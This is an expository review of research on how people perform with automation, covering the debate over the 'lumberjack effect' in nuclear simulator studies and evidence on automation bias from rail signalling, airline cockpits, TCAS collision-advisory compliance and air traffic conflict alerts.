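In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong advice did more harm when the display gave pilots instructions than when it only showed where the ice was. Some researchers expect a similar pattern wherever people work with automation. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the idea that higher trees fall harder. They predict that the more of a task people leave to a machine, the better they do in routine work and the worse they do when the machine fails.

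Nuclear power is a good field for testing this because full-scope simulators reproduce the whole control room and the plant's behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment with licensed crews in such a simulator and found no loss of performance or awareness with more automation. Supporters of the lumberjack effect disputed nearly every part of the experiment, and the argument was still going on four years later.

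### How the lumberjack effect relates to automation bias

A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation is higher when the machine takes over later steps or does more of the work at each step. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a surgical navigation system in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, their 2020 reply to Jamieson and Skraaning. Surgeons with a highly automated version should be faster and more accurate than surgeons with a less automated one while the system works, but the consequences should be worse when it makes an error.

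Automation bias could produce this pattern, because people who leave diagnosis and response to a machine may stop checking the readings that would reveal its errors. But people can also do badly after a failure without having trusted a wrong message, because they are out of practice or need time to work out what state the system is in.

Automation bias can also occur without a lumberjack effect. In the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid caused errors, but making it more automated did not clearly cause more.

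The predicted harm from more automation could be a larger drop in performance when the automation fails, or lower performance after the failure than with little automation. Suppose operators with little automation score 80 in routine work and 70 after a failure, while operators with a lot of automation score 90 and 70. The second group drops 20 points instead of 10, but does no worse than the first after the failure. If it scored 60 after the failure, it would do worse. Designers have more reason to worry about lower performance after a failure, and a study needs to measure routine work to detect a larger drop.

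### What the 2014 meta-analysis measured

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) provides the main evidence for the effect. It combined 18 studies, each of which varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task. Each also measured performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening in the system), or both. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but worse performance after failures and poorer situation awareness.

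Onnasch and colleagues used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, to compare such different experiments. They ranked the degrees of automation in each study and then the results, treating two results as different only if the difference was statistically significant. Tau is +1 if the results rise with every step in automation and −1 if they fall with every step. If no results differed significantly, they counted the study as zero. If a study has three degrees of automation and only the result for the highest differs from the other two, tau is ±2/√(3 × 2), or ±0.82.

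This method ignores the size of an effect, so improvements of one second and one minute can both count as +1. It also scores any study too small to produce a significant result as zero, whichever way its averages differ.

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students. Two of the four tested military personnel on tasks that did not fully match their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and the airline pilots of the icing experiment. Ten of the 12 correlations from these four studies were zero. The exceptions were +1 for the pilots' routine performance and −0.82 for routine performance in one of the military studies, although the model predicts that routine performance will improve.

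Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little support in complex work, but one of the military studies had six participants and the other had three in each condition, so their zeros are weak evidence. Only the study of controllers contributed a correlation for performance after a failure. The icing experiment has no entry for that measure, although the difference between its two displays fits the model. That difference did not replicate, so it supports the model only weakly, though more than a zero would.

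Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, concede that it lacked data from real operators in complex settings. They explain that few such data existed in 2013.

### A stuck valve at Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning's data came from a 2002 experiment that the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, had run for another purpose. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew did this once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system, which automated a different share of the work each time.

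Each session began with a periodic test that took about 30 minutes and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant was not in the state that the next step required. The crew was supposed to close a block valve in the same line.

A disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, then brought the relief system into use. Later the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again. If the crew did not close the block valve quickly each time, the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant. The crews faced a different stuck valve and a different disturbance in each of their four sessions.

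The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' response time, performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the lumberjack model predicts that it will fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Failure of the plant and failure of the aid

Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed, not the procedure system. In the cockpit example, an engine fire is a failure of the plant, while a false fire warning is a failure of the aid. A working aid should help people deal with a plant failure, so more automation might well improve the response to a stuck valve. They argue that testing the lumberjack effect would require the procedure system itself to stop working, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition.

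This objection is decisive on the question of automation bias. The procedure system did not give the crews a wrong recommendation, so they could not make a commission error. The experiment is also a poor test of omission errors, because a system that stops in the middle of a test gives the crew a reason to look for a problem. Its null result therefore does not conflict with the 1998 simulator experiment in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false warning.

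The objection is less convincing as a defence of the lumberjack effect, which is supposed to cover automation failures of any kind. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They distinguish three types. In an elementary failure, a function stops working, for instance because it has lost power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed, but with false sensor data or in a situation its designers did not foresee. The third type is a breakdown between people and automation, for instance when the display does not show which mode the automation is in.

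By this standard, a procedure system has failed its crew if a stuck valve stops it from continuing. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published 15 commentaries on the article, and even one of Jamieson and Skraaning's harshest critics accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different classification but also considered failure from the operator's point of view. Operators care about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of its support as a failure.

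For automation bias, the useful distinction is between automation failures that produce a wrong message and those that suppress a necessary one. The crew can make a commission error when a faulty sensor makes the computer announce a fire, but not when a power cut blanks the screen.

The argument about types of failure also matters for laboratory studies, most of which use random failures with no cause that participants could discover. One commentator who runs such experiments acknowledged that participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in aviation and defence, by contrast, often know when they can't rely on it. If so, experiments with random failures may overstate how often experts miss an error in familiar conditions. Expert knowledge should help much less in situations that neither the operators nor the designers foresaw, but laboratories rarely study these. Two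 other commentators sorted 93 failures from driving experiments into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories and found only two studies that had used a systemic failure.

### What the crews knew and how they felt

The rise in situation awareness is the only Halden result that is the opposite of what the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness with a questionnaire at the end of each session. Operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with plant experts' ratings.

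Wickens and colleagues argue that this measure captures general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Another critic adds that a questionnaire at the end of a session measures what operators understand by then, though they may have been confused when the valve stuck.

General knowledge can't fully explain the result, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation and their knowledge of the plant would not have changed with the procedure system. Unless the result is due to chance, the questionnaire must have measured something that differed between conditions. Perhaps operators with more automation had more time to think about the plant as a whole. But to notice that an aid is wrong, people need a different kind of knowledge, such as the current state of a valve.

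Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire by describing its origin. Halden researchers had earlier tracked operators' eyes to see whether they attended to the important displays, and the eye-tracking scores were related to scores on an established test of awareness. The questionnaire was an easier way to get similar information. This relationship partly supports the eye-tracking method, but it does not establish that a questionnaire about importance measures the same thing.

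The result is also less strong than it looks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation, give an effect size of 0.30 for awareness, meaning that automation accounted for 30 per cent of the relevant variation. They give 0.41 for the operators' ratings of how well they cooperated with the automation and 0.20 for their ratings of being out of the loop, or losing touch with the process. These figures are not comparable. For a test of any difference between the four conditions, the effect size follows from the test statistic F and its two degrees of freedom:

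(df₁ × F) / (df₁ × F + df₂)

In the general test for awareness, F was 2.68 with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, which gives an effect size of 8.04 / 71.04, or 0.11. The 0.30 comes from a narrower test for a steady rise across the four degrees of automation. That test is legitimate because the model predicts a trend, but a fair comparison would require applying it to the ratings too. By the general test, automation had a larger effect on both sets of ratings than on awareness.

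The operators' ratings also fit the model, since they found it harder to cooperate with the more automated versions and felt more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues accuse Jamieson and Skraaning of playing down evidence that did not suit them. One of the 2024 commentators similarly argued that experts who dislike high automation may be aware that an unexpected event could exceed their capacity.

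Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model does not predict opinions, and that the crews may have disliked a system because it was new to them. Their caution is reasonable, because what professionals say about automation can differ a lot from what they do with it, as it did for the pilots in the 1998 experiment. Still, the ratings suggest that automation may have had drawbacks for these crews.

### Eight crews

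Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews were too few to detect a difference in performance. A rough calculation supports this. With eight crews each working in two conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference extends 0.84 standard deviations to either side (2.365/√8 ≈ 0.84). If the changes in crews' response times with automation averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the data would be compatible with automation slowing crews down by 50 seconds or speeding them up by as much.

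In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. To address the objection about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put the statistical power of the larger analysis at 94 per cent, and the effects on response time and performance were again far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This is better evidence than the original result, but the 94 per cent figure refers to an effect of a particular size, and a smaller effect could still matter in a reactor.

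One commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour "no effect" over a specified alternative. A Bayes factor of 10 would mean the results are ten times as probable if automation makes no difference as under the alternative. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the outcome would depend on subjective assumptions about the likely size of the effect. The meta-analysis can't provide that estimate because it recorded the order of results, not their size. The lumberjack model therefore doesn't predict how many seconds a crew should lose, so it is hard to refute with any method.

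The number of crews matters even more for studying surprise. All four sessions contained a stuck valve, so only the first could surprise a crew. With eight crews and four conditions, about two crews used each degree of automation in their first session. In the AutoCAMS experiments, students who had seen the aid fail early on rarely followed its next wrong diagnosis. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the crews did not simply learn the solution, since some never found the block valve and others found it late. But a crew can expect a valve to stick without knowing what to do about it, and that expectation may be enough to keep the crew alert.

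The remaining objection is that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the result inconsistently, listing it as routine performance in their 2018 tables but presenting it as performance after a failure in their 2020 article. Without a routine measure, the experiment could detect an outright loss in performance after a failure, but not a larger drop from a higher starting level.

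A new experiment could easily add a better questionnaire and a measure of routine work. The other two problems affect almost every study of professionals. Experts are hard to recruit, so samples are small, and in realistic scenarios it is hard to separate an error by the aid from everything else that is going wrong.

The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about the burden of proof. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the model as a universal prediction, which a few good counterexamples should call into question. Their critics treat it as a claim about probabilities, so they consider a null result in one control room weak evidence against it, and they point to the many accidents in which automation played a part. Accident reports show that experts can lose track of automation, but not that more automation makes this more frequent, because nobody counts the days when nothing goes wrong.

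### Three more nuclear simulator experiments

A related experiment at the French electricity company EDF did measure routine work. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, while the degree of automation had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after failures. They regard this as inconsistent with the lumberjack model. It is inconsistent with automation making performance after failures worse, but if routine performance improves and performance after a failure stays the same, the drop from one to the other is larger.

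Judging from the test statistics, the experiment had only six participants. Most were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, although a summary table in the same presentation describes them as licensed operators. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about crews.

In 2009, Halden researchers gave operators automation that could take a plant from a cold start to half power. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They found 17 probable cases, had plant experts examine them, and concluded that performance had not declined as expected. But all the operators had a high degree of automation, so there was no comparison group with less.

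They also tried to measure the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment. They counted how often and for how long controllers, protection systems and other automatic devices were active, and how often people took over from them manually. Depending on the formula, they could rank the scenarios in almost any order. This makes the lumberjack effect hard to apply to a real plant, because its prediction is useless if nobody can tell which of two control rooms is more automated. Automation bias is easier to study in this respect, since a researcher only has to know what the aid recommended and whether it was right.

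### Novices at Idaho National Laboratory

Experiments at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear research, found drawbacks of automation that the Halden experiments had not, but with very different participants. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments with an imaginary chemical plant. Participants had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. In the first experiment, 101 psychology students had so much trouble controlling the plant that the results were hard to interpret. The second used 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had experience as process operators. They trained for a day, had to run the plant for ten minutes without a shutdown, and then came back for four sessions.

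They worked at four degrees of automation. The intermediate version suggested actions for them to confirm, and the adaptable version let them hand over parts of the process to the automation.

| Degree of automation | Seconds out of limits in the minute after a change in production | Seconds out of limits in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
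| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

This is the strong form of the lumberjack effect, because full automation produced the best performance in normal operation and the worst after a fault. The evidence that automation reduced awareness is much weaker. When the simulation paused and participants had to recall recent events, they scored 5.81 out of 6 in manual operation and 5.73 in automatic. The shutdown figures also depend heavily on one participant, who had 23 shutdowns after faults. The rates imply a total of about 45 in the whole experiment.

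In some of the faults the automation failed, and in others a pump gradually lost power without warning, which is a failure of the plant, like the stuck valve at Halden. Le Blanc and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of fault, but their results suggest that whether the plant or the aid failed may not be enough to explain why the Halden crews showed no loss of performance. Expertise may also be part of the explanation. Even among the Idaho participants, the average time out of limits after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Licensed operators have years of practice, and they work in crews with written procedures. The two experiments differ in all of these respects, so they cannot show which one matters.

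### Rail signallers in London

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six professional signallers on automation they used every day. The signallers came from a large London signal box, where each had worked for at least five years, and they controlled trains in their training simulator. They set every route by hand, used fixed automatic routes, or let Automatic Route Setting, a system that reads the timetable and resolves conflicts between trains, set the routes. After 15 minutes of normal running, a researcher announced that a platform had closed, and the signallers had to direct trains around it for another 15 minutes.

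The simulator's performance score rose from 75 per cent with manual control to 82 per cent with fixed routes and 85 per cent with Automatic Route Setting. Average workload fell from 5.0 to 3.8 and then 2.7 on a nine-point scale. Both results match the favourable half of the lumberjack effect, in experts using a real system. Balfe and colleagues could not test the other half, because the simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour and they knew of no validated measure of awareness for signallers. When the platform closed, workload rose most steeply under the highest automation, from 1.8 to 3.7, but it was still lower than with manual control.

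With Automatic Route Setting, the signallers spent an average of six minutes in every 15 leaning back and watching the screens, compared with less than half a minute under manual control. When the platform closed, they sat up and began to block sections of track with electronic reminders, which keep the system from sending trains there. They used these reminders far more with Automatic Route Setting than in the other conditions, apparently because they knew that it makes poor decisions during disruption and wanted to limit what it could do. This suggests that they were not leaning back out of complacency.

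These signallers did not simply accept the automation's decisions, but they had years of experience with its weaknesses, and the researcher had told them about the disruption. A signaller who leans back during normal running might still miss a bad route they had no reason to expect, and the experiment included no such route.

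## Evidence from airline operations and air traffic control

The signallers in Balfe and colleagues' study knew that a researcher was watching them and that a platform had closed. To learn how professionals use automation on an ordinary working day, researchers have used accident investigations, voluntary reports, cockpit observers, and recordings of responses to real alerts. Accident investigations provide the most vivid cases but the weakest basis for estimating how often automation bias occurs, because investigators don't examine the flights on which nothing went wrong.

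### Accidents and the missing denominator

A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, studied dependence on automation in 28 accidents and 47 major incidents. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite two earlier reviews, both from 1994, that looked at monitoring in general. In one, ICAO found that the crew had not monitored properly in half of 24 accidents in which pilots flew towards terrain without having lost control. In the other, the US National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of 37 airline accidents caused by crews.

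These percentages are shares of accidents, and a safety regulator needs shares of flights. Let f be the share of all flights on which the crew relies too much on automation, and let r be how many times more likely an accident is on those flights than on others. The share of accidents that involve over-reliance is then

f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

If investigators find over-reliance in a third of accidents, crews might over-rely on 1 per cent of flights and be about 50 times as likely to crash when they do. They might also over-rely on a third of flights with no effect on safety, or on half of flights with half the risk of other flights. Investigators can't tell which is true from accidents alone, because studying more accidents would only make the one-third more precise. It wouldn't show how often crews over-rely or how much over-reliance changes the risk.

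An accident can still establish that an error happens in real operations if investigators can tell which error it was, but that is often hard. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca in Cyprus without proper cabin pressure. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) reconstruct how such a flight might look to the captain. In their reconstruction, maintenance staff have left the pressurisation selector in manual mode. During the checks before departure, the captain glances at a panel whose switches are almost always in their usual positions, and answers that the pressurisation is set. After take-off, the pressure gauge has moved off zero, so it seems normal at a quick look.

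On the Helios flight, a horn warned that the cabin altitude was too high. The captain had heard the same horn before every flight, during tests of the take-off warning. A caution light drew attention to a cooling fan, and the captain got up to look at its circuit breakers. Both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the automation kept the aircraft on its programmed route until it ran out of fuel over Greece.

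The accident is good evidence of poor checking and of a confusing horn, but weak evidence of automation bias. The crew did not follow a wrong message, so they made no commission error. It was not an omission error either, because the warning sounded. The pilots apparently misunderstood it, although it was correct. Pressurisation is normally automatic, so the crew may have stopped checking it properly, which would be complacency. But people who have checked a panel hundreds of times may see the selector where they expect it to be, whether or not they trust the system behind it.

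Hindsight makes it easier to apply this label. An investigator who knows how the flight ended starts from the selector and sees an obvious cue that the crew ignored, but to the crew the selector was one knob among many, and they later faced a familiar horn and a light that pointed to a different problem. If the horn had been faulty, their decision to keep climbing and deal with the fan would have looked sensible.

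### The dispute over complacency

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more general objection in 2004. They called complacency a "folk model", an everyday notion that seems to explain an event but only renames it. An investigator sees that a crew missed something, infers that the crew was complacent, and then uses complacency to explain the miss. No evidence could count against such an explanation, because the missed event is the only evidence for it.

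In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended several concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had attacked, including situation awareness and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcome and use them to make falsifiable predictions.

Which side is right in a particular case depends on the available records. In the AutoCAMS experiments, Manzey and colleagues had a record of each student's checks and a standard to compare it with, so they could test a charge of complacency, and in many cases the evidence did not support it. After an accident, investigators seldom know where the pilots looked, and they have no agreed standard for how often a careful crew would have looked. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is therefore strongest for accident reports, which are also where the term "complacency" has the most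 influence on policy.

### Reports that pilots choose to send

Voluntary reports cover many more events, most of them harmless. Sumwalt and colleagues used NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where US pilots can report their own mistakes. They drew about 800 reports from 1992 to 1996 and analysed the first 200 in which an airline crew had failed to keep track of the aircraft's path, its automation or its systems.

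In 64 of the 200 reports, the crew had not monitored the automation adequately. Most of these involved confusion about the active mode, a wrong entry that nobody noticed, or both. One crew had set an altitude of 24,000 feet and engaged the automatic navigation, which should have brought the aircraft down to that height by a certain point. The aircraft did not descend, and the pilot did not notice. This closely resembles the unannounced failures in the 1998 simulator experiment, so pilots do encounter and miss such events outside the laboratory.

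Only 24 of the 200 reports cited boredom, complacency or over-reliance on automation as a contributing factor. Fatigue, stress and illness were cited slightly more often, in 27. The most common competing task was programming the flight management computer. It was mentioned in 52 reports, 36 of which described some difficulty with it. In these cases operating the automation took up the crew's attention, which is almost the opposite of the crew becoming complacent and failing to monitor it.

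The pilots' explanations also mix causes. One pilot came within a few knots of stalling during a climb while reading charts, and blamed over-reliance on the autopilot. The pilot added that the colleague might have noticed the low speed if the passenger announcement had waited until the aircraft was level. Over-reliance and a bad division of work explain this event equally well.

Sumwalt and colleagues had expected warning systems to catch most of the errors. In the 187 reports that specified how the error was detected, the crew detected it in 100, air traffic control in 84 and an onboard alert in only 23, with some errors detected in more than one way. On average, aircraft had strayed 1,100 feet from their assigned altitude before anybody noticed.

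An event reaches the database only if somebody notices it and the pilot decides to report it and knows enough to describe the cause. ASRS gives pilots some protection from penalties, so they have a strong reason to report an altitude error that a controller has just seen, but little reason to report that they forgot to check a gauge. Altitude deviations made up 54 per cent of the consequences in the sample, which probably reflects this incentive as well as the real pattern of errors. A crew that accepts a wrong message and comes to no harm may never find out that the message was wrong. Sumwalt and colleagues warn that their figures cannot be used to infer how common such errors are.

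In a 1994 study, Mosier, Skitka and Korte searched the same database for over-reliance on automation. Of the incidents in which they suspected it, 77 per cent involved a probable failure of monitoring, according to a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey. That figure lacks the same denominator, and it may be partly circular, since a lapse in monitoring is one of the main reasons to suspect over-reliance.

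Reports can also mislead about the circumstances in which errors occur. In about 60 per cent of the reports Sumwalt and colleagues studied, crews were doing at least two other flight-related tasks around the time of the error. This is consistent with Parasuraman and colleagues' laboratory finding that people neglect automation when they are busy, but it doesn't show that workload caused the errors. Three-quarters of the errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend, when crews usually have several tasks. To show that workload was the cause, researchers would need to know how often crews are equally busy and make no error.

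### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Observers can record what happens on ordinary flights, which accident reviews and reports leave out. Berman and Dismukes had observers sit behind the pilots on 60 flights by three airlines from two countries and record every deviation from procedure. They counted 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight, with a range of one to 38.

Of the 899 deviations, 391 were in monitoring, or between six and seven per flight. If crews also fail to monitor several times on uneventful flights, an investigator who looks hard enough will find such a failure before almost any accident, which could partly explain the Safety Board's 84 per cent. The comparison is rough, because a lapse serious enough for an accident report is probably worse than most of those on the 60 flights. At all three airlines, for example, the monitoring pilot was supposed to call out when the aircraft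 was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Pilots omitted this call or made it late 137 times, but Berman and Dismukes accept that a busy pilot may sometimes be right to put a radio call first.

The observations closest to complacency are 67 cases in which a pilot was not watching the aircraft, most often as it turned or levelled off under autopilot control. Berman and Dismukes see this as a sign of over-reliance and an understandable reaction to very reliable automation. By Moray's standard, these cases do not yet prove complacency, because a pilot who looks away for ten seconds while the autopilot levels off, as it has done thousands of times, may be dividing attention sensibly.

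The observers also saw 43 cases in which pilots answered a checklist item without effectively verifying it. One captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "On". Berman and Dismukes describe this as a possible case of "looking without seeing", the same error that Manzey and colleagues suspected in their students. An observer can't know what the captain perceived, but no computer had suggested the wrong answer. Pilots can therefore make this mistake purely from habit, and some of what looks like trust in an aid may be habit too.

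Crews caught and corrected only 18 per cent of all deviations. They caught more than 35 per cent of deviations in primary procedures, such as a wrongly configured system, but only about 6 per cent of those in monitoring. Monitoring captains caught 27.9 per cent of the deviations that first officers made while flying, whereas monitoring first officers caught 12.1 per cent of the captains'. This is some of the best available evidence on whether a trained second pilot provides much protection, which the simulator studies left unresolved. A second pilot seems to provide some protection, but far less than full protection. However, when a deviation went uncorrected, the observers could not tell whether the other pilot had missed it or had noticed it and kept quiet.

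Pilots with an observer behind them probably follow procedures more carefully than usual, so the true number of deviations may be higher. Line operations safety audits, which are larger programmes of cockpit observation, have the same problem. A working group from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry used audits of more than 9,000 flights, accidents and incident reports in its 2013 report on flight path management. The group concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene.

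Even audits on that scale are too small to estimate a rate of commission errors. If a false engine fire warning occurs on one flight in 100,000, the chance of at least one occurring is 0.06 per cent in 60 flights and about 9 per cent in 9,000. Observers can see how pilots check automation that is working, but they can only guess what those pilots would do if it gave them a wrong message.

### Following collision warnings

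Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing an alert that sounds regularly and is recorded. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft. If it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or level off. Pilots must obey at once, even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025). In the United States, a crew may decline if it can clearly see the other aircraft or believes that complying would be dangerous.

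In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 initial resolution advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years. Warnings in laboratory studies have all been far more frequent.

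They kept the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these, because the radar message did not include the speed limit the pilot had to respect. For the rest, they measured compliance in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. Method B allows five seconds for the pilot to react, followed by a normal acceleration, so a manoeuvre that is still under way can count as compliant.

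| Response after 8 seconds | All operators, Method A | All operators, Method B | Airlines, Method A | Airlines, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 41% | 59% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| No response | not separate | 9% | not separate | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A third of pilots flew in the opposite direction to the advisory according to Method A, but almost none did according to Method B. The difference comes mainly from advisories to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory sounds. The pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at the standard rate, about 480 feet per minute per second. After three seconds of slowing, the aircraft is still climbing at roughly 650 feet per minute, so Method A can count the response as opposite even though the pilot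 has responded as the standard expects. Michalski and Drozdowski examined such cases and found that most were late responses of this kind. They think Method A may overcount opposite responses but want data from the aircraft themselves to confirm it. The airline association IATA has recommended Method B and planned to add it in 2025 to a dashboard that uses airlines' own flight data.

Method B looks like the better guide to whether pilots accept the advice, because a pilot who climbs more slowly than advised has not rejected the warning. By that measure, only 10 per cent of all pilots and 7 per cent of airline pilots did nothing or went the wrong way. Weak responses are still a safety problem. Airbus cites the finding that crews fail to follow more than 40 per cent of advisories correctly as a reason for functions that help them fly the manoeuvre.

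Pilots' own accounts agree with the lower figure, the 10 per cent found on radar. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries about the five years up to 2017. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots did not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. EUROCONTROL and IATA's leaflet on the same survey, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, gives 15 per cent, but that appears to be the share of pilots with an advisory who had failed to follow at least one. The most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45 per cent, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The agreement between the survey and radar figures could be a coincidence, since pilots and radar analysts may define following an advisory differently.

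A pilot who sees the traffic and ignores the advisory is relying on other information instead of the aid, which is the reverse of automation bias. This can be a mistake, because the aircraft in sight may not be the one that triggered the alert. Seeing the traffic also doesn't explain every case, since Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also failed to follow advisories at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. The radar data don't show why pilots did nothing, so some may have been slow or confused rather than sceptical.

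These results limit what can be concluded from the 1998 simulator experiment, in which all 25 pilots obeyed a false engine fire message. Pilots are trained to act on both fire warnings and collision advisories, yet some do not respond to a collision advisory, even though it is usually more urgent. The two events differ too much to compare the percentages directly. For example, the simulator pilots had far longer than eight seconds and could not look out of the window to see whether the engine was on fire. But the contrast makes it unlikely that pilots simply do what any computer recommends.

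The data also bear on action bias in real flights, although nobody collected them for that purpose. By Method B, pilots followed 63 per cent of advisories to level off but only 31 per cent of those to climb or descend. When the aircraft was flying level and the advisory called for a climb or a descent, 24 of 38 pilots (63 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 47 to 77) showed no response after eight seconds. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots had a general preference for action. However, many pilots who received an advisory to level off were about to do so anyway, and the figures for level flight include business and military aircraft. The most cautious interpretation is that pilots tend to continue with what they had planned, an option that students reading about an overheating car did not have.

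TCAS can also fail by giving no warning. Over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights, or about one in 175, spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with the system in a mode that shows traffic but issues no advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, although some aircraft appeared on several days, which suggests a technical fault. Because the display still shows surrounding aircraft, a crew may not notice that the advisories are missing. These crews were unknowingly at risk of an omission error, but the recordings can't show whether any of them watched the traffic less carefully because they expected a warning.

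An experiment with the same system allows a rare comparison of research and operations. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) report that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs, somewhat more often than airline pilots did on radar by Method B. On average, they were in compliance for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration. Compliance looks poor by the first measure and nearly perfect by the second, so the measure has to be chosen before testing whether a rate transfers from the simulator to airline operations. Training improved compliance in the experiment. An automatic response to advisories also increased full compliance, but it greatly reduced the time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

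### Controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have a similar aid, which warns them if two aircraft are about to come too close. Unlike TCAS, it has a high rate of false alarms, so it can be used to test laboratory predictions about unreliable alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of dependence on alerts, compliance (acting when the alert sounds) and reliance (assuming that all is well when it is silent). More false alarms should reduce compliance, the "cry wolf" effect, and more missed events should reduce reliance. Laboratory data have tended to support both predictions. In these terms, commission errors come from too much compliance and omission errors from too much reliance.

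Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested the prediction about false alarms on real traffic. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how quickly, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other. Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false, and the share varied widely between facilities.

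Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, although the laboratory findings suggested they would. Aircraft at those facilities did not come too close more often either. This may be because controllers were watching the traffic themselves, as they often acted before the alert sounded. They did not need the alert to notice most conflicts, and they could judge a false one at a glance. In a typical laboratory task, by contrast, participants monitor while doing something more demanding, and the alert may be their main reason to look.

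The result is weaker as evidence that the cry-wolf effect never occurs. With only five facilities, a correlation between false alerts and missed responses would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. The facilities may also have differed in traffic and staff experience, and either difference could have hidden an effect. Conflicts that were hard to visualise led controllers to rely more on the absence of an alert and to comply less when one sounded, so they were not fully independent of the aid.

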